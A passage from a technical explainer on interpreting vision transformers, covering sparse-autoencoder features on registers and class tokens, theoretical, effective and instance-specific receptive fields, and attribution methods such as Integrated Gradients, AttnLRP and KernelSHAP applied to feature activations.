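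| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patch tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |

Disturbing the registers causes a large drop in similarity, but the choice of features to remove hardly affects its size. The drop is therefore evidence about the registers as a whole, not about the high-level concepts assigned to their features. In a further test that supports this, replacing one of the four registers with its average value lowered the similarity by only about 0.01, but replacing a second brought the drop to about 0.50. Varma and colleagues suggest that the model can work without one register but fails in much the same way for every image once it loses more.

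The SAEs may also have contributed to the damage. Those trained on registers or high-norm tokens reconstructed these tokens rather poorly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63, and the published procedure lists no step for adding back the reconstruction error.

The result for high-norm tokens needs even more caution because of the model used. Every model has a top 2.37% of tokens by norm, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the small DINOv2 has no real outliers. The drop of 0.31% therefore shows that the model barely depends on the edited features of its highest-norm ordinary tokens. It does not contradict the evidence that outliers in larger models hold information about the whole image. Varma and colleagues note that their analysis covers one layer of one model size and may not generalize.

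### Features that have no place in the image

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, asked which kinds of token each feature fires on. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the base version of DINOv2 with four registers. The model represents each image as 261 tokens: 256 patches, the class token and the registers. For each feature, they totalled the activations at each token position over 1.4 million images and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is high if the activations are spread evenly over the tokens and low if they are concentrated on a few.

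Most features had high entropy and could fire almost anywhere. Among the rest, some fired only in one part of the grid, such as the left side or the bottom. Fel and colleagues suggest that these may reflect the position vectors that the model adds to its tokens at the start, regularities in the training pictures, or simple geometry. If a feature responds only to a position vector, its map is accurate but the image contains no evidence for it, since the feature would fire there whatever the picture showed.

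Exactly one feature fired only on the class token. It was active for every image and closely tied to the class token's position vector, so it seems to mark the class token and carry no information about the image. The class token can still contain plenty of information about the image, in features it shares with other tokens.

Hundreds of features fired only on registers. Fel and colleagues found few objects or parts of objects in common among the images that activated these features. The features seemed to respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style, light patterns cast by water, and wide-angle lens distortion. These descriptions are based on top-activating images, so a feature named for motion blur could instead depend on poor light if the two often occur together.

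An activation map cannot show such a feature, because all 256 patch activations are zero in every image. Someone who looked only at the patch grid would think the feature was dead. By contrast, a map can at least show where the "Despair" feature fires, or the "Elsewhere" features of DINOv2, which fire around an object and not on it.

The alternatives are to rank whole images by the activation or to trace the activation back to the pixels. Tracing works well if the evidence is in particular places. For a class-token feature that Kim and colleagues call "Green Image", the attribution falls on green regions throughout the scene. The evidence for blur or lighting may be everywhere, so an accurate attribution map could be almost uniform. Comparing images where the feature is strong with similar images where it is weak would then probably explain more than any heatmap.

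## Theoretical, effective and instance-specific receptive fields

The term "receptive field" comes from neuroscience. Charles Sherrington used it in 1906 for the area of a dog's skin where touch triggers a scratch reflex, and in 1938 Keffer Hartline applied it to single neurons in the frog's retina. In a vision model, the receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that its value depends on. Researchers now use the term for three different things:

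- The theoretical receptive field contains all input pixels that could affect a unit, given the architecture.
- The effective receptive field (ERF) is the part of the theoretical field with a non-negligible effect on the unit, averaged over inputs.
- The instance-specific ERF (iERF) is the attribution map of one feature's activation on one image.

Effective and instance-specific receptive fields are easy to confuse because Han and colleagues used the older term for the newer kind of map. They traced the "Despair" feature to the spilled pills in one image and called their map of that image an "effective receptive field". Kim and colleagues later added "instance-specific" to the name. An effective receptive field in the older sense describes how a trained network usually behaves, so it could not have located the pills in a particular image.

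### The theoretical field

In a convolutional network, the theoretical receptive field depends only on each layer's window size and step size. If every layer moves a window of k by k pixels one pixel at a time, the first layer gives each unit a field k pixels wide and each further layer adds k − 1 pixels, so n layers give a width of n(k − 1) + 1. A layer that moves its window two pixels at a time halves the width and height of the grid. The field then grows faster in later layers, because each step there spans twice as many pixels of the image.

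The theoretical receptive field of a deep network is often larger than the input image. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, calculated it for several versions of ResNet, a widely used convolutional network. The 152-layer version has a theoretical field 1,451 pixels wide, while the images are only 224 pixels wide.

A pixel outside a unit's theoretical receptive field cannot affect the unit's activation in any image. This guarantee excludes no pixels in a vision transformer, where every token's receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on.

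### Influence as a sum of random steps

Pixels inside the theoretical field have very unequal effects. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures the effect of pixel (i, j) by the gradient ∂y/∂x_ij, where y is a unit at the centre of the output. A pixel in the middle of the field can affect y through many paths in the network, while a pixel at the edge has very few.

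The simplest case is a one-dimensional image and a network without nonlinearities, in which every layer averages three neighbouring pixels. To find the gradient, we start with a 1 at the output and work backwards. Each layer passes a third of the value at every position to the left neighbour, a third to the right neighbour and a third straight down. After one, two and three layers, the gradients are proportional to

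- 1, 1, 1
- 1, 2, 3, 2, 1
- 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

These numbers count the paths from the output to each pixel. After ten layers, 8,953 paths lead to the central pixel and only one leads to each pixel at the edge.

The same calculation describes a random walk. Let X_1, ..., X_n be independent steps, each equal to −1, 0 or +1 with probability 1/3. The gradient at distance t from the centre is then the probability that the sum S_n = X_1 + ... + X_n equals t. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent steps has a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The variances of independent steps add up, and one step has a variance of (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, so

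standard deviation of S_n = √(2n/3)

For a window k pixels wide, the general formula is √(n(k² − 1)/12). In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical distributions multiply to give a round Gaussian spot. The standard deviation therefore grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to depth. With 3 by 3 windows, the widths in pixels are:

| Layers | Theoretical width | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations either side | Share of the theoretical width |
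|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 2.6 | 10.3 | 49% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.2 | 20.7 | 26% |
| 160 | 321 | 10.3 | 41.3 | 13% |

Real networks have unequal weights, many of them negative. Luo and colleagues proved the result for unequal positive weights. For random weights with a mean of zero, the gradient's expected value is zero everywhere, but its variance spreads through the layers as the gradient does above, and so has the Gaussian shape.

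The proof assumes that all layers use the same weights or, in the random case, weights with the same variance up to a constant factor. For ReLU, it also assumes that whether a unit is active does not depend on the weights. The result describes the overall shape, so single pixels can deviate from it. Training breaks some of these assumptions, so the square-root law is only a guide for trained networks.

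Luo and colleagues tested the law on purpose-built networks with 3 by 3 windows. They measured the size of the ERF as the square root of the number of pixels whose gradient was above 4.55% of the central value. On logarithmic axes, the theory predicts slopes of 0.5 for the size of the ERF and −0.5 for its ratio to the theoretical field. The measured slopes were 0.56 and −0.43, so the ERF grew slightly faster than predicted.

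They also found that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output like a transformer's residual connections, make the ERF smaller. In the random walk, a skip connection adds a chance of staying in place. If a share α of the influence stays in place at each layer, each layer adds 1 − α times as much variance as it would without skip connections. With α = 0.9, the standard deviation is about 32% of what it would otherwise be.

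*LT2* (2026) applies a similar argument to text transformers that run the same layers repeatedly and attend only within a window. It takes α to be between 0.9 and 0.99 and concludes that further passes do not extend the effective range. The random walk supports only the weaker conclusion that, with a fixed α, the range grows slowly, with the square root of the number of passes.

### Measurements in convolutional networks

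Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had measured the actual size of receptive fields before the theory existed, and without gradients. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and covered a small square of 11 by 11 pixels in each. They moved the square in steps of 3 pixels, which gave about 5,000 altered copies per image, and recorded how much each copy changed the unit's activation. The result was one map per image. They then shifted every map to put the unit's firing position in the centre, and averaged the maps. For a network trained to recognize scenes, the widths in pixels were:

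| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 |

A network trained on objects gave almost the same widths. The measured field is close to the theoretical one in the first layer and little more than a third as wide in the last. Occlusion and gradients measure the field in quite different ways, so their agreement makes this pattern more credible.

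Training enlarges the ERF. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with a theoretical field of 505 pixels to label street scenes, and the diameter of its ERF grew from about 100 pixels to about 150. They trained another ResNet, with a theoretical field of 74 pixels, on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Its ERF also grew but still did not fill the image.

In trained ResNets, extra depth seems to add little. *Dead Pixel Test* fitted Gaussians to the ERFs of the last convolutional layer:

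| Network | Theoretical width | Standard deviation of the ERF (horizontal) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 60.6 |

The theoretical field more than triples from the first network to the last, while the ERF stays about the same size. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) computed the ERF after each of the four stages of ResNet-50, averaged over 5,000 photographs. The ERF's standard deviation grew by a factor of 2.29 on average from one stage to the next, where the network halves its grid. The three networks in the table halve the grid the same number of times but have different numbers of layers between halvings, so the halving probably affects the ERF's size more than depth does.

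The Gaussian shape is also only approximate. *Dead Pixel Test* found a checkerboard pattern inside the ERFs, with large differences between adjacent pixels. Windows of odd width that move two pixels at a time cover some pixels more often than others, and these differences accumulate over several layers. Changing the windows to even widths and retraining removed the pattern.

### Measurements in vision transformers

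Raghu and colleagues compared ERFs in ResNets and vision transformers by averaging the size of the gradient over 32 images. The transformer's ERFs were larger than the ResNet's in the lower layers and became much more global about halfway through the network, while the ResNet's grew gradually. The transformer's centre patch still had a strong influence. This influence was far weaker in the output of attention, before the residual connection added the old token back, so much of it comes through the residual connection.

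The pattern is similar in the last layer. In *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that the ERF of the central token is brightest on its own patch and much fainter on the others, with nearby patches somewhat brighter than distant ones. Unlike those of ResNets, these ERFs did not look Gaussian.

The preference for nearby patches comes from training. With random numbers in place of the learned position information, nearby patches contributed no more than distant ones. Models of different sizes had the same ERFs before training, but the larger model had the wider ERF afterwards.

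*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) tested the role of training more directly by training vision transformers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that cross an animal's retina before birth. The receptive field grew steadily from layer to layer in trained models but barely grew in untrained ones. When the researchers scrambled the order of the images, the growth disappeared. The architecture was the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Retinal waves are very unlike photographs, though, so the receptive field sizes may not carry over to models such as CLIP.

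Other recent measurements confirm that a model with access to its whole input can still use mostly the nearby parts. *VisionHOPE* (2026) averaged ERFs over 50,000 ImageNet images, using features from the second processing block of each network. The ERF of DeiT-S, a standard vision transformer, was concentrated around the centre, although its attention covers the whole image. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) found a similar gap in models that predict a function's values from known points. One of these models connects all points to one another, but its ERF remained local after training.

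### Why an average cannot explain one activation

An averaged map can look local even if most of the influence in every image comes from far away. These results therefore don't establish that the patch under a token is usually the evidence for the features that activate there, although they seem to suggest it.

Suppose that a token at the centre of a 256-patch image always takes 20% of its influence from its own patch and 80% from the patch containing the main object. Over many images, the object appears equally often at each of the other 255 patches. In the average, the token's own patch keeps its 20%, while every other patch gets 80%/255, or about 0.3%. The averaged map therefore shows a centre about 64 times as bright as the even background. This resembles the ERFs measured in vision transformers, yet in each image four fifths of the influence came from a single patch elsewhere in the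 image. The measurements do not show that real models behave this way, but they cannot rule it out.

Both *Dead Pixel Test* and the 2023 study of vision transformers note that the gradient map of a single image depends strongly on that image, and average over many images to remove this dependence. Averaging is sensible for describing a network, but it removes the image-specific information needed to explain why a feature fired in one picture.

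*Adaptive Learned Image Compression with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) provides a real example. It shows ERFs averaged over 24 photographs and ERFs for a single photograph of parrots, computed at two neighbouring points. The new model's map for the point on the background covers mostly blades of grass and largely skips the parrot beside it, while its map for the point on a parrot covers the bird's red feathers. The earlier models in the comparison have similar round spots at both points, so an average would lose little for them, but it would hide the main finding about the new model.

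The usual ERF averages over the entries of a token as well as over images. The 2023 study took their mean and then computed its gradient. The result describes a position in the grid and cannot distinguish between features. If one feature at a token depends on content from the patch itself and another depends on content that attention has copied from elsewhere, both have the same ERF.

Zhou and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it measures one unit at a time. But it centers each map on the position where the unit fires before averaging the maps, which works well only if the evidence always lies at the same distance and in the same direction from that position. For the "Despair" feature, averaging would probably blur the pills into the background, so the separate maps would be more informative.

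### Definition of the instance-specific field

Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the model*, noted that the ERF of Luo and colleagues does not describe individual images, and proposed a way to compute a separate map for every position in every image. For an SAE feature k and an image I, Han and colleagues define the field as

iERF_k(I) = { (p, A(p | f_k, I)) : p in I }

Here p is a patch of image I, and A(p | f_k, I) is the attribution score of p for the activation of feature k. The iERF is the set of all patches with their scores, and a heatmap is one way to display it.

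Each iERF belongs to one token, so a feature that is active at 30 tokens in an image has 30 iERFs, and these may differ. The definition sets no threshold, so anyone who wants to say which patches are the evidence must decide how high a score has to be.

The definition also leaves the attribution method open, so an iERF is only as accurate as the method used to compute it. Han and colleagues computed iERFs with four methods, among them AttnLRP, which passes scores backwards through attention by fixed rules, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the image. Before averaging, the occlusion maps of Zhou and colleagues also fit the definition, with the change in activation as the score.

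The table compares the three notions:

| | Theoretical field | ERF | iERF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | a position in the architecture | a position or unit in a trained network | one activation in one image |
| Depends on | layer sizes and connections | weights and the set of images | weights, image, feature and attribution method |
| In a vision transformer | the whole image | mostly the token's own patch, with some use of others | can be any part of the image |

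### Building the field from sharing ratios

The method in *Respect the model* is called Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD). It works on the vector of all channel values at one grid position, which the researchers call a pointwise feature vector. In a convolutional network, the vector v_j at position j is a sum of pieces, one from each position i in the window below it:

v_j = Σ_i v̂_{i→j}

Each piece is the vector v_i from the layer below, multiplied by the window's weights for that position, plus a share of the layer's constant offset. The offset doesn't come from any particular position, so SRD divides it in proportion to the lengths of the vectors v_i. This division is a convention, and another would give slightly different results.

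The sharing ratio measures how far each piece points in the direction of the final vector:

μ_{i→j} = ⟨v̂_{i→j}, v_j⟩ / ‖v_j‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. Because the pieces add up to v_j, the ratios add up to 1. Suppose v_j = (3, 4) is the sum of (4, 2) from position A, (0, 3) from position B and (−1, −1) from position C. The squared length of v_j is 25, and the ratios are

- A: (4 × 3 + 2 × 4)/25 = 0.80
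- B: (0 × 3 + 3 × 4)/25 = 0.48
- C: (−1 × 3 − 1 × 4)/25 = −0.28

C has a negative ratio because its piece points against the final vector.

SRD then builds the field layer by layer, starting at the image. The iERF of an input pixel is the pixel itself, with a score of 1. For every later position,

iERF(v_j) = Σ_i μ_{i→j} iERF(v_i)

If A takes half of its vector from pixel 1 and half from pixel 2, B takes a quarter from pixel 2 and three quarters from pixel 3, and C takes everything from pixel 3, the scores are

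- pixel 1: 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40
- pixel 2: 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.52
- pixel 3: 0.48 × 0.75 − 0.28 × 1 = 0.08

The scores again add up to 1. Where a skip connection joins two layers, the sum includes the positions of both.

A pixel's score is a sum over every path through the layers from that pixel to position j, where each path contributes the product of the ratios along it. The random walk is also a sum over paths, but it gives every path through n layers the same weight, (1/3)^n, so the result depends only on the number of paths. SRD calculates each path's weight from the vectors in the particular image, so a few strong paths from the edge of the field can outweigh many weak ones from the centre.

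SRD decomposes the vectors as they are before ReLU, because ReLU erases the information about what kept inactive units inactive. *Respect the model* supports this choice with an experiment that recorded which units were on or off for each image, then imposed that pattern on the network while feeding it an empty image. VGG16, a convolutional classifier, classified 57.5% of the ImageNet images correctly this way, compared with 69.8% when given the real images. The pattern, which includes the inactive units, therefore contains much of the information that the network uses.

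### How well the ratios work

*Respect the model* tested SRD mainly as a method for explaining class scores. It computed a heatmap for each class as a weighted sum of the fields in the last convolutional layer, with weights derived from Grad-CAM. One of the tests, called fidelity, measures how well the scores in a heatmap correlate with the class score, on 752 images:

| Heatmap | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
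|---|---|---|
| SRD, 28 × 28 grid | 0.206 | 0.142 |
| SRD, full resolution | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| Grad-CAM, 7 × 7 grid | 0.175 | 0.128 |
| Plain gradient, full resolution | 0.093 | 0.063 |

SRD had the best fidelity of all the methods when it stopped at a 28 by 28 grid. When it traced the evidence to the pixels, as an iERF requires, its fidelity fell by more than 40% in ResNet-50 and by two thirds in VGG16, where the plain gradient did better.

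SRD's heatmaps were also harder to manipulate than those of the five other methods. The researchers slightly altered 100 images to move each heatmap towards that of another image while keeping the class scores almost the same, and SRD's heatmaps changed least. Resistance to manipulation is useful where someone may want to deceive the user, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because a heatmap that did not depend on the image could not be manipulated either.

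The recursion above explains the whole vector at a position and does not depend on feature k, so two features that fire at the same position would get the same map. To explain a single SAE feature, Kim and colleagues instead start from its activation and trace it back through the SAE's encoder and then through the model.

Kim and colleagues also use SRD only for convolutional networks, and compute the iERF with AttnLRP for vision transformers. If the attention weights are held fixed, the output of an attention layer is a sum of contributions from other tokens, so one could calculate sharing ratios in the same way. But these ratios would leave out a patch's influence on the attention weights themselves, which mattered for patch D in the four-patch example.

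## Attributing a feature's activation to the input

Most attribution methods were developed to explain class scores, but they work for any number that depends on the image. Han and colleagues therefore replaced the class score with the feature's activation and used existing methods to find the patches that contributed to it. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) had proposed the same step for neurons in language models, collecting the texts that activate a neuron most and then attributing its activation to the words.

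### The procedure

To explain one activation of an SAE feature, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose a feature k, an image and a token p, usually the token where the feature peaks.
2. Run the image through the model up to the SAE's layer and compute the activation f_k(x_p). Later layers play no part.
3. Send credit for the activation back through the SAE encoder to the token x_p.
4. Send the credit from x_p back through the transformer's layers to the input.
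5. Combine the scores within each patch into one score.

In the encoder step, the gradient of an active feature with respect to the token is row k of W_enc, whatever the image. All other tokens in that layer start with no credit, because a patch-level SAE reads only one token. Going backwards, the first attention layer passes some of the credit to the tokens that p attended to, the next passes it to the tokens that those attended to, and so on, until every input patch may have a score.

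Each colour value in a patch has its own score. Adding these scores gives a negative total for a patch that lowered the activation. Kim and colleagues instead take the length of the vector of scores, which is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. If a patch has two scores, +3 and −3, the sum is 0 but the length is about 4.2. A map of lengths shows where the influential content is, but not whether it raised or lowered the activation.

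The patch scores may not add up to the activation, even when the method distributes all of it, because some of the credit can go to the model's biases, the position embeddings or the class token's initial embedding, which are not part of the image.

### Which activation to explain

Attribution usually targets the peak token, but the resulting map leaves out the evidence for the other tokens where the feature fires. Suppose an image shows two piles of pills. The feature's activation is 5 at a token that receives information about the left pile and 4 at a token that receives information about the right pile. A map for the peak token would show only the left pile.

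Taking the sum of the feature's activations over all tokens as the target would show both piles. A single backward pass is enough, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. But many weak activations can outweigh a strong one. Fifty tokens with an activation of 0.2 contribute 10 to the sum, twice as much as a peak of 5. Weighting each token by its own activation reduces the problem, because the peak then contributes 25 and the fifty weak tokens together contribute 2. Kim and colleagues use weights of this kind to trace how a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one.

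If a feature fires only on the class token, that token is the only possible target for attribution. If the feature also fires on patch tokens, the attribution maps for the class token and the patch tokens may differ, because the class token has its own queries and gathers information from different places.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) show in *What Pixels Are Enough?* how much the choice of target can matter, although they explain whole vectors and class scores rather than single features. They looked for the pixels that a vision transformer needs to keep a chosen output unchanged. These pixels formed a compact region on the main object when the output was the class token, but were spread across the object when it was the full set of patch tokens.

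Methods that hide parts of the image may also move the feature's peak. Ro and colleagues found that outlier tokens jump to other patches when the crop shifts by a single patch, and hiding a patch could plausibly do the same. If the target is fixed at the original token, it would then drop to zero while the feature was still active elsewhere, and the method would wrongly treat the hidden patch as essential. The sum over tokens is a safer target for features whose peak moves this way.

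### Gradients

Let F(u) be the chosen activation as a function of the pixel values u_1, ..., u_n. The simplest score is the gradient:

G_i = ∂F/∂u_i

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. The gradient measures how sensitive the activation is to a small change in pixel i, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed. If the activation has levelled off, so that more evidence no longer raises it, the gradient is zero even for the pixels that caused the activation.

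Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives a score closer to a contribution:

u_i × ∂F/∂u_i

For a function that is a weighted sum of the pixels, this is exactly what pixel i adds. For other functions, it can be misleading near a threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that computes ReLU(u − 10). When u is just below 10, the unit is off and u gets a score of 0. When u is 10.1, the activation is only 0.1, but u gets a score of 10.1 and the offset gets −10.

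SAE features are units of this kind because each has a learned offset and a ReLU. A weakly active feature can therefore have large scores on its map, and two nearly identical images can have very different maps if the feature is just above its threshold in one and just below it in the other.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy and can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. Achtibat and colleagues report that this noise is much more visible in vision transformers than in language models.

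### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the problem of flat gradients by looking at more than one image. They choose a baseline image u', such as a black picture, and fade from it to the real image along a straight line. At each step they compute the gradient, and then they average:

IG_i = (u_i − u'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(u' + α(u − u'))/∂u_i dα

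Here α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real image. The scores have a property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = F(u) − F(u')

The pixels' scores thus add up to exactly the difference between the activation on the image and on the baseline. In the four-patch example, 3 units of evidence from patch A reach token D, and the feature's activation is ReLU(3 − 0.5) = 2.5. If the attention weights stay fixed, gradient times input gives A a score of 3. Along the Integrated Gradients path, the feature is off for the first sixth and has a slope of 3 for the rest, so A's score is 3 × 5/6 = 2.5, which equals the actual activation.

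In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. If the scores do not add up to the difference that completeness requires, the number of steps is too small.

The scores depend on the baseline in two ways. First, the factor u_i − u'_i is zero wherever the image has the same colour as the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the feature detects black eyes. Second, the scores explain only the rise in activation above its value on the baseline. A feature that responds to plain backgrounds may already be strongly active on a blank baseline, leaving little or no rise to explain.

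Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline gives an output near zero, but they warn that this is not enough. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" became zero. Using this picture as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the explanation. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, and they note that both a black image and random noise meet this condition.

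Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against, and in some cases using several references. They note that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. Many vision models subtract the average colour from each image first, so for them an input of zeros is medium grey, not black. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the plain gradient's lack of a reference a weakness, because the gradient describes the model only at a single point.

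The straight line from baseline to image is also a choice. Other paths keep completeness but may give different scores to two inputs that play the same role (*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, 2025). Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line meets such requirements. Others later found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved corrected versions of the uniqueness claims under other sets of conditions. The theory can therefore justify Integrated Gradients only to someone who accepts one of these sets.

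### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the activation into shares and passes them backwards one layer at a time. The share that a neuron holds is its relevance. Suppose neuron j receives z_ij from each neuron i in the layer below, and these inputs add up to z_j. The basic rule is

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

where R_{i←j} is the relevance that neuron i receives from neuron j. If neuron j has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs are 6 and −2, they receive 3 and −1. A neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each of them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what goes to the offsets.

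For networks of linear layers and ReLUs, the original rules give the same result as gradient times input up to a scaling factor, as Shrikumar and colleagues note. LRP becomes a distinct method when researchers change the rules to reduce noise or to handle other operations. Transformers need such changes because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the image. AttnLRP uses these rules:

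- **Linear layers:** the basic rule with a tiny constant added to z_j, so that the division never fails. In vision transformers, a variant that gives extra weight to positive contributions reduces the noise.
- **ReLU and similar functions:** the relevance passes through unchanged, because there is one input and one output.
- **Products:** each factor receives half of the relevance. This applies to attention weight times value and to query times key.
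- **Softmax**, which turns attention scores into weights: if s_i is the weight computed from score x_i, and R_i is its relevance, the score receives x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j). The rest goes to a bias term and disappears from the map.
- **Normalization layers:** the divisor counts as a constant, so the relevance passes through unchanged.

An earlier variant, CP-LRP, also treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values. In the four-patch example, CP-LRP would assign all 3 units of evidence at token D to patch A, while AttnLRP would assign 1.5 to A's value and 1.5 to the attention weight that D places on A.

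To follow the relevance through the softmax, we need D's attention scores. D attended 0.75 to A and 0.25 to itself, a ratio of 3 to 1, so the two scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. We set A's score to 1.10 and D's own score to 0. A's score receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41, and the bias term takes the remaining 1.09. Half of the 0.41 goes to A's key and half to D's query. In total, A gets 1.71 and D gets 0.21.

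AttnLRP therefore gives patch D some credit for directing the evidence to its own token, which CP-LRP cannot do. But the amount is partly a convention. If both attention scores were higher by 1, the softmax would produce the same weights, yet D's credit would fall from 0.21 to 0.02. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP in general because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

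The rule for products also implicitly uses zero as a baseline. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split by asking what each factor adds compared with setting it to zero. Since a product is zero if either factor is zero, both are equally necessary and get half each. A different baseline would generally give a different split.

AttnLRP has many rules but needs only a single backward pass with modified gradients. This pass also produces a relevance for every neuron along the way. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes a close relative of AttnLRP as the input times the modified gradient. The main practical difficulty is supplying a rule for each kind of operation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes this easier by working on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software records automatically, so it does not need separate instructions for each architecture.

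Explanations described only as "LRP" may come from quite different calculations. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the step through the multilayer perceptron's activation function.

### Hiding patches

The methods so far need access to the model's gradients or internal values. Another method is to hide patches and measure how the activation changes. The simplest version hides one patch at a time, which takes 256 forward passes for an image of 256 patches. This version can miss evidence that appears in more than one place, because the remaining copies keep the feature active.

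Shapley values, a concept from game theory, deal with this by considering patches in combination. The method starts with all patches hidden, reveals them one by one in some order, and records how much each patch changes the activation. The Shapley value of a patch is the average of this change over all possible orders. The values add up to the activation on the full image minus the activation on the fully hidden one.

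An image with 256 patches has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of visible and hidden patches, so nobody can compute the exact values by trying them all. KernelSHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced, estimates them by linear regression. Let z be a list of d zeros and ones that marks which of the d patches are visible, |z| the number of visible patches, and v(z) the activation on the masked image. KernelSHAP looks for patch scores φ_i that minimize

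Σ_z π(z) (v(z) − φ_0 − Σ_i φ_i z_i)²

with the weights, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives them,

π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|))

C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| patches out of d. The formula gives infinite weight to the fully hidden and the fully visible image, so the method fits these two exactly. The solution equals the Shapley values when the fit uses all masks. In practice, the method uses a small random sample of masks, so the result is an estimate.

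The weights are largest for masks that show almost none or almost all of the image. With 256 patches, the masks with one visible patch have about 64 times the total weight of the masks with 128. A vision model probably saw few images with a single visible patch in training, so its activations on them may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary pictures.

The replacement for a hidden patch has the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients. It could be black, grey, blurred or taken from another image, and each choice defines a different v(z) and therefore different Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that KernelSHAP's regression can be no better than the values of v(z) it fits.

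*RISE* (2018) hides random parts of the image and requires no regression. It draws a coarse random mask, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it slightly, then multiplies the image by it. After many masks, the score of pixel i is

a_i = E[F(u ⊙ M) × M_i] / E[M_i]

M is the mask, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and E is the average over masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that if the masks contain only zeros and ones, the score is the average activation over the images where pixel i is visible. A pixel that has no effect still has a score equal to the average activation over all masks, so only the differences between pixels are informative.

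Hiding patches takes a lot of compute to explain one activation, since every mask needs a forward pass. But a researcher can reuse those passes for every feature in the image, whereas gradient methods need a new backward pass for each one. Gradients need much less compute for a few features, but masking may need less for thousands of features in one image. Achtibat and colleagues compare the compute needed for a single target, where LRP has a clear advantage.

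With a TopK SAE, hiding a patch can also turn a feature on by weakening other features that had ranked above it. The patch then gets a negative score, even though its content did not affect the feature's own detector.

### Masks that preserve the activation

A preservation mask is a small part of the image that is enough to keep an output at its original value. Trędowicz and colleagues find such masks by optimization, with a method called SEAMS. Each pixel has a mask value M between 0 and 1, and the method builds a mixed image from three versions of the picture:

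ũ = M ⊙ u + M'' ⊙ u_dist + N ⊙ u_blur

Here u_dist is a strongly distorted copy of the image, u_blur is a heavily blurred copy, and the three weights add up to 1 at every pixel. A budget α, which starts at 0.25, limits how much of the original remains visible. SEAMS then adjusts the mask and the budget to minimize

E‖g(ũ) − g(u)‖² + λα

The output to preserve is g, and E is the average over small random changes to the mixed image, such as shifts and blurs. The first term is small if the output stays the same, and the second rewards small masks.

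The output can be anything that has a gradient, so an SAE feature's activation would qualify, though Trędowicz and colleagues tested only class probabilities, class tokens and sets of patch tokens. For a single feature, the squared error might require the mask to include patches that lower the feature's activation, which may be unwanted. Hiding those patches raises the activation above its original value, and the error penalizes this increase.

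Filling the masked regions with a blurred copy of the image avoids large black areas, but the attribution still depends on the baseline because the blurred copy shows the rough layout of the scene. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe their masks as sufficient together with this fill.

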